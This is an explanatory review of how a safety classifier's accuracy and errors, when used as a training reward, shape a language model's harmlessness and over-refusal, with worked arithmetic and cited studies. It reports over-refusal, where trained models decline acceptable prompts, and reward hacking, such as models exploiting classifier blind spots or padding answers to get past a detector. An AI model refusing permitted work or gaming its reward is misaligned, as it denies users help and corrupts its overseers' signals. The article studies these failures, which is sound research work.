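# How the capacity of a safety classifier used in training affects harmlessness and helpfulness

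## How a safety classifier becomes a training signal

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of training meant to stop a language model from producing harmful answers. A common method uses two models. The trained model, which most papers call the policy, writes answers, and the safety classifier scores them for harm. A training algorithm uses the scores as reward, so that answers with good scores become more likely. A classifier does the scoring instead of people because a training run produces far more answers than anyone could read.

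The developer's rules reach the trained model only through the classifier's scores, so the classifier's errors become part of the training signal too. Few experiments have directly tested how much this matters or how much a larger classifier helps.

A trained model is harmless if it does not produce content that the developer's written content policy forbids, and helpful if its answers do what the user asked, correctly and completely. A model that refused every request would be harmless but useless, so developers also track over-refusal, which means declining a request that the policy allows. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, gives a typical borderline case in which a user asks the model to classify a piece of hateful text, without asking for any new hateful text, and the model should comply. Evaluations often report both kinds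 of failure together. *ThinkSafe* (2026), for example, reports rates of harmful responses on three benchmarks and the rate of over-refusal on the benign prompts of a fourth, XSTest.

### The training loop

Suppose the prompt is "Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix?" The trained model samples several answers, which differ because sampling is random. One lists the combinations and warns against them, another refuses, and a third gives instructions for making a toxic gas on purpose. The safety classifier scores each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the trained model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop repeats with new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this loop as the last of three steps, after developers have trained a model to follow instructions and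 then built the model that does the scoring.

Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an extra copy of the language model, called the value function, to predict the answer's final score at each token (a word or piece of a word). PPO raises the probability of the answer's tokens if the actual score is higher than predicted and lowers it if the score is lower. The difference between the actual and predicted scores is called the advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) added a clip, which removes the incentive to shift a token's probability further once an update has moved it past a set margin. This helps prevent one batch of unusual scores from changing the model too much.

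Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function, which, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out, is typically as large as the trained model itself. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and grades each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $r_i$ is its score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the classifier scores each passed answer 1 and each flagged answer 0, and it passes 12 of 16 answers. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passed answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each flagged one −1.73. If all 16 answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the classifier provides no training signal on that prompt.

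Both algorithms usually include a penalty on drift. Developers keep a frozen copy of an earlier version of the model, normally the starting point, and measure the KL divergence between the two: the average, over the trained model's own answers, of how much more probable the trained model makes them than the frozen copy does, on a logarithmic scale. In PPO the penalty comes off the reward, and GRPO puts it directly into the training objective. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the PPO version as

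$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{score}} - \lambda_{\text{KL}} \, D_{\text{KL}}$$

and set $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ to 0.001. With a divergence that was typically below 100, the penalty typically came to less than 0.1, and they remark that it might have been wholly unnecessary. So the KL term limits drift in principle, but a developer can set it so low that it hardly constrains anything.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the loop at full scale. DeepSeek ran GRPO with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers per step, and a KL coefficient of 0.001. It replaced the frozen copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the KL penalty limited drift within each stretch but not over the whole run. For general prompts it used two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and each prompt belonged to only one set. The reward on a safety prompt therefore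 included nothing for usefulness, apart from checks on format and language. DeepSeek used the scoring models only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer exposure risked reward hacking, in which the score rises without the answers improving.

### Guard models, graders and reward models

The word "classifier" covers three rather different things.

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned specifically to label a prompt, or a prompt with an answer. Llama Guard and WildGuard are well-known examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, names the category of harm and, for answers, marks whether the answer is a refusal. The Qwen team built it by supervised fine-tuning on over 1.19 million examples, each paired with the correct output. Larger Qwen models labelled some of these examples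 by vote, so what a guard model labels as harmful may depend on how other models labelled its training data. To turn the label into a reward, a developer maps it, or the probability the guard model assigns to it, to a number.

A grader is a general language model with the rules written into its prompt. In the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues, the grader judges one narrow yes-or-no proposition at a time, such as whether the answer contains a short apology or criticises the user's morals. Its output is the probability it assigns to "yes". The researchers found that language models judge narrow propositions more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy at once. They tuned the prompts by hand against only 518 answers, which they had labelled themselves. To change the rules, they edit the prompt, whereas a guard model would need new training data.

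A reward model learns from comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training fits a score $r$ so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, only the differences between its scores carry meaning. A difference of 0.1, which was typically the most that the KL penalty of Bai and colleagues came to, corresponds to a 52.5% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. A safety reward model is trained on comparisons about harm, but the distinction between safety reward models and guard models is not strict. The safety reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* outputs a number, but its training data resemble a guard model's: 106,000 prompts with answers individually labelled safe or unsafe.

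### Size, accuracy and calibration

The word "strong" can refer to several properties of a classifier, including its capacity and its relative capacity. Capacity is the classifier's size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or in the computing power used to train it. Relative capacity is the classifier's capacity divided by that of the model being trained, so an 8-billion-parameter guard model that scores a 70-billion-parameter model has a relative capacity of about 0.11.

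A classifier's accuracy, or how often it gets the answer right, doesn't depend only on its size. The Qwen team compared guard models on English answers by F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Google's guard model, ShieldGemma, averaged 62.2 at 9 billion parameters and 65.9 at 27 billion, while the team's own smallest Qwen3Guard model averaged 82.0 with 0.6 billion. The comparison favours Qwen3Guard somewhat because it counts the better of two strictness settings on each benchmark, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 16-point lead over a model 45 times larger. Accuracy also depends heavily on the training data and on how closely the classifier's definition of harm matches the benchmark's.

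Calibration is how closely a classifier's scores match the actual probability that a text is harmful. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, explain it with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. A score of 0.7 means the classifier is more certain that a text is toxic than it would be at 0.5, not that the text is more severely toxic. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are toxic. A classifier can separate harmful from harmless text correctly at some threshold and still be badly calibrated. That is tolerable for a yes-or-no filter, which depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls, but a reward may use the score itself. GRPO subtracts the mean of a group's scores and divides by their spread, which cancels a uniform stretching of the scores but not an uneven distortion. Bai and colleagues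 found their reward models less well calibrated at the high end of the scale, which is where training pushes the answers.

### Why a reward is different from a filter

Besides scoring answers for reinforcement learning, developers can use a classifier to remove harmful examples from a dataset before fine-tuning. They can also use it to find and label prompts, as Mu and colleagues did with a moderation model when they assembled their safety prompts. Or they can sample two answers, use the classifier to pick the safer one, and keep the result as a preference pair. *Constitutional AI* (2022) popularised the use of a language model's own judgements of harm to build such pairs. Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model or for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which, as Lambert describes it, fits the language model to the pairs without a separate reward model. In all of these uses,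 the classifier's errors end up in the trained model, although with a fixed dataset the classifier judges each example only once and a person can check the labels before training starts.

Safety classifiers are best known for their use outside training, as filters on finished products. The filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks the ones it flags. If it wrongly blocks an answer about breast cancer screening, one user loses one answer, but the model doesn't change and the developer can loosen the threshold the next day.

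When the same false alarm feeds into a reward, the training update makes the flagged answer less likely. Because the same weights produce every answer, the update also makes similar answers less likely, including answers to prompts that never appeared in training. After enough of these updates, the model avoids questions about breasts or cancer even when no classifier is running. Loosening the classifier's threshold afterwards doesn't undo this, so the developer has to train the model again.

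The second difference, probably the more important one, is that a reward is applied to answers that change in response to its own scores. A filter is applied to answers from a model that nobody has optimised against it, so its error rate in use should be fairly close to its error rate on a test set of similar answers. When a classifier used as a reward passes a harmful answer or overrates an empty one, training reinforces that answer as if it deserved the score, and the next round of samples contains more like it. Bai and colleagues say that the trained model may exploit any failure of robustness in the scoring model to gain reward without behaving any better in the eyes of human evaluators. Training also samples many answers, which gives such failures many chances to be reinforced. At 512 answers a step, the 400 steps in which DeepSeek used its scoring models produced about 205,000 answers,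 though some of those were answers to mathematics and coding problems that the scoring models did not score.

### History: from toxicity filters to reward models

The side effects of training with a classifier showed up before reinforcement learning became the usual method. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. In one experiment, they scored its training corpus of web text with the toxicity classifier Perspective API, removed every document above a threshold and retrained the model from scratch. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. With no prompt, the chance that the classifier rated at least one of 25 samples as toxic fell from 16% to 4%, and human raters agreed that toxicity had gone down.

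The drawbacks came from the classifier's false alarms. Perspective API was trained on online comments, and toxicity classifiers often treat words such as "gay" as signs of abuse because they appear so often in abusive comments. The filter therefore removed friendly and neutral text about minorities along with the insults. The strictly filtered model predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its predictions worsened most on text about women and ethnic minorities and on tweets in African-American English. After the strongest interventions, human raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective API still rated as very likely toxic to be non-toxic, so lowering the score further might not have made the model safer. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that other detoxification methods also worsened predictions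 most on minority text, and traced this to the same accidental correlations in the toxicity data.

A year later, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran into a different form of the problem when they trained assistants with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Many of their early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and would recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on harmlessness, and a model only has to recognise a harmful request to produce it, which is much easier than learning to be helpful.

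The data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers in the harmlessness comparisons. The reward model therefore learned a lot about what to avoid but very little about good replies to dangerous requests, such as explaining the danger and trying to dissuade the user. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. The researchers also found that a reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, and that larger reward models were more accurate on both and depended less on the exact mix of data.

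The researchers then varied the reward model's size directly, training models of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every model learned from a 52-billion-parameter reward model; in another, each learned from a reward model of its own size. For a small model, the two sets differ only in the reward model's capacity. Training against the small reward models eventually gave poor results, and the researchers concluded that larger ones are more robust. This is early evidence that the reward model's capacity matters, but it has two limitations. The reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness together, and the researchers evaluated the results with another 52-billion-parameter reward model, which may share some of the errors of the large one used in training.

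## How classification errors turn into refusals or harmful answers

A safety classifier makes a false alarm when it flags acceptable content as harmful, and a miss when it passes harmful content as safe. When the classifier's scores serve as reward, false alarms push the trained model towards refusing and misses push it towards harmful answers. A weak classifier usually makes more of both errors, but the damage can fall almost entirely on helpfulness. Some simple arithmetic with invented numbers illustrates why.

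### A model with two actions

Suppose the trained model can do only two things with a prompt: answer it or refuse. Answering earns a reward of $h$ for helpfulness, and the model loses $c$ if the classifier flags the answer. A refusal earns 0, and the classifier never flags it. Some prompts are acceptable, and all answers to them are harmless. The other prompts are harmful, and so are all answers to them. The classifier flags a share $f$ of the answers to acceptable prompts (its false-alarm rate) and a share $t$ of the answers to harmful prompts (its catch rate). On average, answering earns

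$$h - fc \ \text{ on an acceptable prompt} \qquad \text{and} \qquad h - tc \ \text{ on a harmful one.}$$

Answering an acceptable prompt beats refusing it if $h/c$ is above $f$. Refusing a harmful prompt beats answering it if $h/c$ is below $t$. So the reward favours the right behaviour on both only if

$$f < \frac{h}{c} < t.$$

The width of this window, $t - f$, is Youden's J, a statistic introduced in 1950. It equals 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmless and harmful answers equally often. At 0, no choice of $h$ and $c$ gives the right behaviour on both kinds of prompt. Developers rarely know $f$ and $t$ exactly, so a wide window helps by leaving room for error when they set the reward.

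Now let $h = 1$ and $c = 10$, which puts $h/c$ at 0.1, and compare two classifiers.

| | Strong classifier | Weak classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate $t$ | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| False-alarm rate $f$ | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Youden's J | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Average reward for answering a harmful prompt | −8.5 | −6.5 |
| Average reward for answering an acceptable prompt | +0.8 | −2.0 |

Under both classifiers, the model does better by refusing harmful prompts. The weak one misses a quarter of the harmful answers, but the penalty on the other three quarters is so large that answering still loses 6.5 on average. The same penalty applies to false alarms, so under the weak classifier the model also does better by refusing acceptable prompts. With $c = 10$, answering harmful prompts would beat refusing them only if the classifier missed more than 90% of harmful answers, whereas refusing acceptable prompts beats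 answering them once the false-alarm rate exceeds 10%.

With the weak classifier, a penalty below 1.33 causes the opposite problem, because training then rewards answering harmful prompts as well as acceptable ones. Between 1.33 and 3.33, training rewards answering acceptable prompts and refusing harmful ones. So a weak classifier doesn't make over-refusal inevitable in this model, but the developer has to choose the penalty much more carefully.

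With a guard-only reward, which depends on the safety classifier alone, $h$ is 0, so $h/c$ stays at 0, outside the window, even if $c$ is lowered. Answering an acceptable prompt earns $-fc$, which is below 0 for any false-alarm rate above zero. Even with the strong classifier's 2% false-alarm rate, refusing everything earns the highest reward. The reward for safety prompts in DeepSeek-R1's training was close to guard-only, although the separate helpfulness prompts probably pushed the model towards answering.

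### Adding the KL penalty

So far the trained model simply picks whichever action earns more. The KL penalty on drift softens this. If training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the best achievable odds of answering are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward for answering minus the reward for refusing. Suppose the model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of answering, or 90%, and $\beta$ is 1. On acceptable prompts, the weak classifier gives $9 \times e^{-2} \approx 1.2$, so the model answers only about 55% of them. The strong classifier gives $9 \times e^{0.8} \approx 20$, or about 95%. If the model starts with the same odds on harmful prompts, it ends up answering 1.3% of them under the weak classifier and 0.2% under the strong one. A safety test would show two models that look much alike, although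 one of them refuses nearly half of the acceptable prompts.

A stronger KL penalty would protect helpfulness but reduce safety. With $\beta = 10$, the model trained with the weak classifier answers 88% of acceptable prompts but also 82% of harmful ones. In practice, the penalty tends to be very weak. With rewards on the scale used here, a coefficient as small as DeepSeek's 0.001 would barely constrain the model, and with long enough training, the weak classifier would cause it to refuse almost every prompt.

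### What the model leaves out

Besides refusing or answering in full, a model can shorten an answer, hedge it or leave out the detail that tends to trigger the classifier. These changes make the answer worse without turning it into a refusal. The rates $f$ and $t$ also change during training, partly because the model learns to exploit some of the classifier's errors.

The model's most serious simplification is probably that it treats acceptable and harmful prompts separately, as if training on one had no effect on the other. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that when a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned to refuse toxic prompts, its probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. Updates on toxic prompts had a particularly large effect on responses to prompts that only look toxic. The training data paired toxic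 prompts with refusals, so this spillover doesn't depend on false alarms, and a perfect classifier wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

The two-action model gives a similar result if the trained model can't distinguish the acceptable prompts in some group from the harmful ones and so has to treat them all alike. If a share $s$ of the group is harmful, the strong classifier flags a share $0.02 + 0.93s$ of the answers. With $h/c$ at 0.1, refusing the whole group is the better action once $s$ exceeds about 9%. A better classifier can't entirely prevent these refusals of acceptable prompts, because they result partly from the trained model's inability to distinguish them from harmful ones.

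### Random and systematic errors

Two classifiers with the same 30% false-alarm rate can lead to different model behaviour, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the prompt or answer, such as a keyword or the format. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

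Take the weak classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.30, with $h = 1$ and $c = 10$ as before:

- If the errors are random, every answer to an acceptable prompt has a 30% chance of a flag, whatever it says. The model does best by refusing all acceptable prompts.
- If the errors depend on wording, the classifier might flag the 30% of answers that contain a word like "kill", including answers about how to stop a computer program. An answer that says "terminate" instead passes every time and earns the full 1. The model can learn to use that word and keep answering.
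- If the errors depend on the topic, the classifier might flag every answer on 30% of the acceptable topics. No rewording helps, and answering costs 9 each time, so the model learns to refuse those topics and answers the rest.

The same average rate thus leads to refusing all of the acceptable prompts, none of them or 30% of them.

Egashira and colleagues tested errors triggered by wording by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker with deliberate errors. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the models dropped the mark and eventually did about as well as with an error-free checker. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that got past the language detector. Both improved at arithmetic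 after a delay.

It's unclear whether a safety-trained model would do the same. The arithmetic models couldn't earn a reward by refusing, so they had to find a correct answer that passed. A model in safety training can, and it might settle on refusing before it finds the acceptable wording.

The researchers note that if a mathematics checker rejects everything in one domain, the model gets no useful signal there and at best stops improving. A safety classifier that flags every good answer on a topic but passes refusals instead pushes the model strongly towards refusing. For example, in a GRPO group of 16 with one refusal and 15 good answers, the refusal gets an advantage of +3.87 and each good answer gets −0.26.

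### What studies of noisy verifiers found

Most research on training with an unreliable scorer comes from mathematics and coding, where a verifier checks whether an answer is correct, often by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on a program. In these studies, a "positive" is an answer that the verifier accepts, whereas for a safety classifier it is usually a text that the classifier flags. A false positive in these studies, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, therefore corresponds to a miss for a safety classifier. A false negative, a correct answer that the verifier rejects, corresponds to a false alarm. Youden's J is the same under either convention.

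Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show why J matters for random errors. If the true reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, the average reward that the model actually receives is

$$J \times \text{true reward} + (1 - t).$$

The last term, the miss rate, is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the training algorithm subtracts the group's mean, leaving the true reward multiplied by J. The weak classifier in the example passes 70% of harmless answers and 25% of harmful ones, so J, the difference between these rates, is 0.45, compared with 1 for a perfect classifier.

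In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model mathematically how these errors affect a whole GRPO training run. In their model, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero when J is positive, stays constant when J is 0 and grows when J is negative. When J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change its final result, so training with a J of 0.5 would need roughly twice as many steps as training without errors. They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipping the verifier's results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. The table shows how many it solved after 1,410 steps.

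| Youden's J | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning. It is less certain whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one, because training stopped after two passes through the data. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about this. Their analysis implies that runs with a KL penalty settle at a point that depends on J, so more training wouldn't necessarily bring the noisy runs level with the clean one.

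The threshold seems to hold less consistently across other models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, a Qwen model scored 76% on a mathematics benchmark without flipped rewards and still reached 72% when the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

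Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) are more optimistic in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems and tried 25 combinations of verifier miss rate and false-alarm rate, each from 0.05 to 0.50. The score was the average share of unit tests that the model's programs passed, with a small deduction for answers that contained no code block. With an error-free verifier, the score rose from 0.487 before training to a peak of 0.900. The peak was 0.892 with both error rates at 0.05 and 0.781 with both at 0.50.

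The researchers give several reasons for caution about the apparent finding that a verifier no better than a coin toss can still be useful. They ran each combination with a single random seed, and the best result in the grid, 0.906, came from a combination with more errors than the one that scored 0.892, so small differences mean little. The deduction for a missing code block stayed accurate throughout, so the model could still learn to format its answers properly when the test results were worthless.

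The grid also can't show whether misses or false alarms do more damage. In the experiment, one random draw per prompt could turn every pass among its 16 answers into a fail, and another could turn every fail into a pass. If only one of these flips happened, all the answers got the same result and the model learned nothing from the tests. If both happened, the ranking of the answers reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change how likely either outcome is.

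Errors that affected answers individually were more damaging than errors that affected whole groups. At a 10% error rate, reversing the results for whole groups gave a peak of 0.891, while reversing them for individual answers gave 0.864. The 0.864 figure comes from only two seeds, but individual errors are arguably closer to those a safety classifier makes, since it judges each answer separately.

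### Why injected noise may understate the harm

The most important difference between these experiments and safety training is that the classifier never flags a refusal. The result that J above 0 is good enough assumes that all good answers face the same risk of a false alarm, which is at least a reasonable starting point in mathematics. In safety training, a refusal and a helpful answer to an acceptable prompt are both harmless, but the weak classifier passes the refusal every time and the helpful answer only 70% of the time. A positive J means that harmless responses score higher than harmful ones on average, but refusals can still score higher than helpful answers.

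For the same reason, a correction that works in mathematics can fail here. Cai and colleagues show how to rescale the rewards, when the error rates are known, so that a correct answer earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0. With the weak classifier's error rates, their formula gives a pass a reward of 1.67 and a flag −0.56. A helpful answer to an acceptable prompt then earns 1 on average, as intended, but a refusal always passes, so it earns 1.67.

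Real errors also tend to repeat, while injected noise is usually drawn afresh each time and partly cancels out over many examples. The toxicity classifiers in Welbl and colleagues' experiments, for example, tended to flag friendly text about gay people. A safety classifier with this bias will make the same error throughout training, pushing the model the same way with every update. Plesner and colleagues say their injected errors don't represent persistent blind spots of this kind.

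In another experiment, a language model that predicted whether each unit test would pass replaced the tests themselves. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's ratings kept rising. The 0.704 peak is lower than any in the grid of injected errors, including the cell where both error rates were 0.50. This is consistent with the idea that a real judge's errors do more damage than random ones, but there was only one run per judge, and the two judges differed in more than size. Random errors can also do severe damage. In the main experiment, where a single random draw could reverse a whole group's results, an error rate of 50% lowered the average peak to 0.599.

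How predictable errors affect training depends on what the verifier gets wrong. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", their models' accuracy fell to nearly zero. In another test, they narrowed the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted. This lowered the initial miss rate, but training came out worse because the wrong answers it still accepted all lay on one side of the correct answer. Neither the initial error rates nor J predicted these results.

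Systematic errors aren't always so harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a working set of unit tests that already let through some wrong programs that looked like honest attempts. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which flawed tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, yet accuracy on new problems hardly changed and the errors didn't grow over 800 steps. The model apparently had no easy way to produce more of the wrong programs that passed. Refusing is much easier, which is a reason to expect false alarms in safety training to have a larger effect than this result suggests.

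A developer may not see the damage in the training statistics. In the two-action example with the KL penalty, the weak classifier at first flags 27% of the model's responses to acceptable prompts. After training it flags about 16%, which looks like progress, but the whole drop comes from refusals. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related result for misses. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones, the complete record of training looks the same whether or not the wrong ones exist, so no monitoring method that relies on that record alone can detect them. The paper proposes auditing a sample of the accepted answers with an independent source of correct labels. Detecting false alarms requires the same kind of audit for flagged answers, and a separate count of refusals on prompts that the content policy allows.

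## How the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness is measured

To measure how a safety classifier affected the trained model, researchers test how often the model still produces harmful content, how often it refuses acceptable requests, and how good its other answers are. Another classifier or grader usually scores the answers, and it also produces false alarms and misses.

### Harmlessness

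The most direct measure of harmlessness is the share of answers that contain no disallowed content. This share depends on the prompts as much as on the model, so researchers mostly use public sets of harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 such requests, 400 of them text-only, on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical weapons and harassment. The main score is the attack success rate, the percentage of test prompts that get the model to do what the request describes. Testers can send the requests as they are or wrap them in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training.

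For most requests, the judge is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that the researchers fine-tuned. It counts an attempt as a success even if the answer is wrong, such as spyware code that doesn't run. This separates the tested model's tendency to comply with harmful requests from its ability to carry them out. The researchers also found that changing only the permitted length of the answer could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods that searched for set phrases. They fixed the length at 512 tokens.

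*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 313 forbidden questions whose answers people can check. The benchmark also measures how useful a harmful answer is. The grader decides whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and specific the answer is, following instructions reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). Scores run from 0 to 1, and a refusal scores 0. Safety training that makes a model's answers vague can therefore improve its StrongREJECT score even though the model is as willing as before to help with harm.

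HarmBench and StrongREJECT can give opposite results for the same model. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with different safety classifiers supplying the reward, and ran each setup twice with different random seeds. With WildGuard as the classifier, HarmBench attack success fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and 6.3% in the other, but the StrongREJECT score rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031, respectively. The rise may not matter much, since all the StrongREJECT scores are close to zero, but judged by StrongREJECT alone, the training made the model slightly less safe.

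Automated judges have particular trouble with answers that agree to help but provide nothing useful. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that prompted judges recognise refusals well, but one of them gave these empty answers an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, even though it had been explicitly instructed to treat them as harmless. Judges also identify violent content better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

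Researchers still used both benchmarks in 2026, but not always with the same judge. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) scores both with its own short yes-or-no prompt. *SafeStart* (2026) relies mainly on Llama Guard 3 and uses the HarmBench classifier only as a secondary check, partly because the StrongREJECT questions don't match the format of that classifier's training data. Two papers that report a "StrongREJECT" result may therefore have measured different things.

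Harmlessness scores are safer to compare within one paper than across papers. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) scored 15,822 answers with two judges. Their overall rates of harmful answers were 53.6% and 50.0%, but they ranked the tested models almost identically. Such agreement may not hold everywhere, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that are accurate on one model's answers can be much less accurate on another's, sometimes little better than chance. Safety training changes how a model writes, so a judge might be less accurate after training than before.

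### Over-refusal

XSTest has 250 safe prompts with wording that tends to trigger refusals, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench is much larger, and researchers often use its Hard subset of 1,319 prompts. The score on both is the share of prompts that the tested model refuses, usually as judged by a guard model or grader.

XSTest can miss large differences in how often models refuse safe prompts. Lee and colleagues trained two models with WildGuard, and both refused 9.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, but one refused 59.1% of OR-Bench-Hard and the other 19.6%. XSTest also has only 250 safe prompts. At a refusal rate of 8%, that gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a gap of less than about five points between two models may well be due to chance.

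Whether a refusal counts as a mistake also depends on the content policy, so Mu and colleagues removed 52 of the 250 XSTest prompts because they fell outside the scope of OpenAI's policy for the experiment. A researcher who skips this check may count correct enforcement of the policy as a classifier error.

Refusals of harmful and benign prompts also need separate counts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a combined refusal rate of 96.6% for a model trained with a guard-only reward and tested on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. A model that refused only the harmful prompts would score 90.5% on this set, close to the 100% of a model that refused everything. If the 96.6% covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused at least 135 of the 210 benign ones, and possibly all of them.

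### Helpfulness

The usual measure of helpfulness is a win rate. Two models answer the same instruction, a grader picks the better answer, and the win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins. AlpacaEval does this with 805 general instructions, and Arena-Hard with more difficult ones. Graders may favour whichever answer comes first, so *Safety Mid-Training* swaps the order half the time, while Lee and colleagues run every comparison in both orders. Graders may also favour longer answers, so it helps to report answer lengths. The win rate also depends on the opponent. Lee and colleagues use the model before safety training, so 50% means no change.

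Win rates can show a decline in answer quality that refusal rates do not. When Jev, a commercial classifier, supplied the reward, Llama's refusal rate on XSTest fell from 8.0% to 6.0% in one run and 7.2% in the other. On OR-Bench-Hard, it fell from 28.7% to 25.6% and 15.7%. But the model won only 22.7% and 34.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. On acceptable prompts, the reward only discouraged refusals, so training did nothing to preserve the quality of the answers.

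Conversely, a model may answer ordinary instructions normally and still refuse anything that sounds sensitive. Knowledge and mathematics tests are even less likely to reveal this, since their questions rarely resemble harmful requests. OpenAI's model trained on human safety data refused about 15% of acceptable prompts in a human evaluation, but scored 75.6% on the knowledge test MMLU, against 75.9% for a model trained only to be helpful. It scored slightly higher than the helpful-only model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The Qwen model with the 96.6% refusal rate also did about as well as before on competition mathematics, and its Arena-Hard win rate fell by only one point.

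It's therefore better to measure helpfulness on safety-related prompts as well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) did this with about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. A grader sorted the prompts by apparent intent into benign, dual-use and malicious, then rated the helpfulness of each safe answer from 1 (something like a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer). Leaving out unsafe answers prevents a model from earning a high rating by giving detailed instructions for a crime. But the averages for two models may then cover different prompts, so they only make sense alongside the share of each model's answers that were safe.

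### How OpenAI's three models compare

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. They trained one only for helpfulness, one with additional safety ratings from human annotators, and one with rule-based rewards from a grader. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model produced them. They considered 283 of the prompts acceptable and 70 harmful.

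| Training | Answers without disallowed content (Not-Unsafe) | Acceptable prompts not refused (Not-Overrefuse) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}, \qquad \text{for example} \quad \frac{2 \times 100 \times 84.70}{100 + 84.70} = 91.7$$

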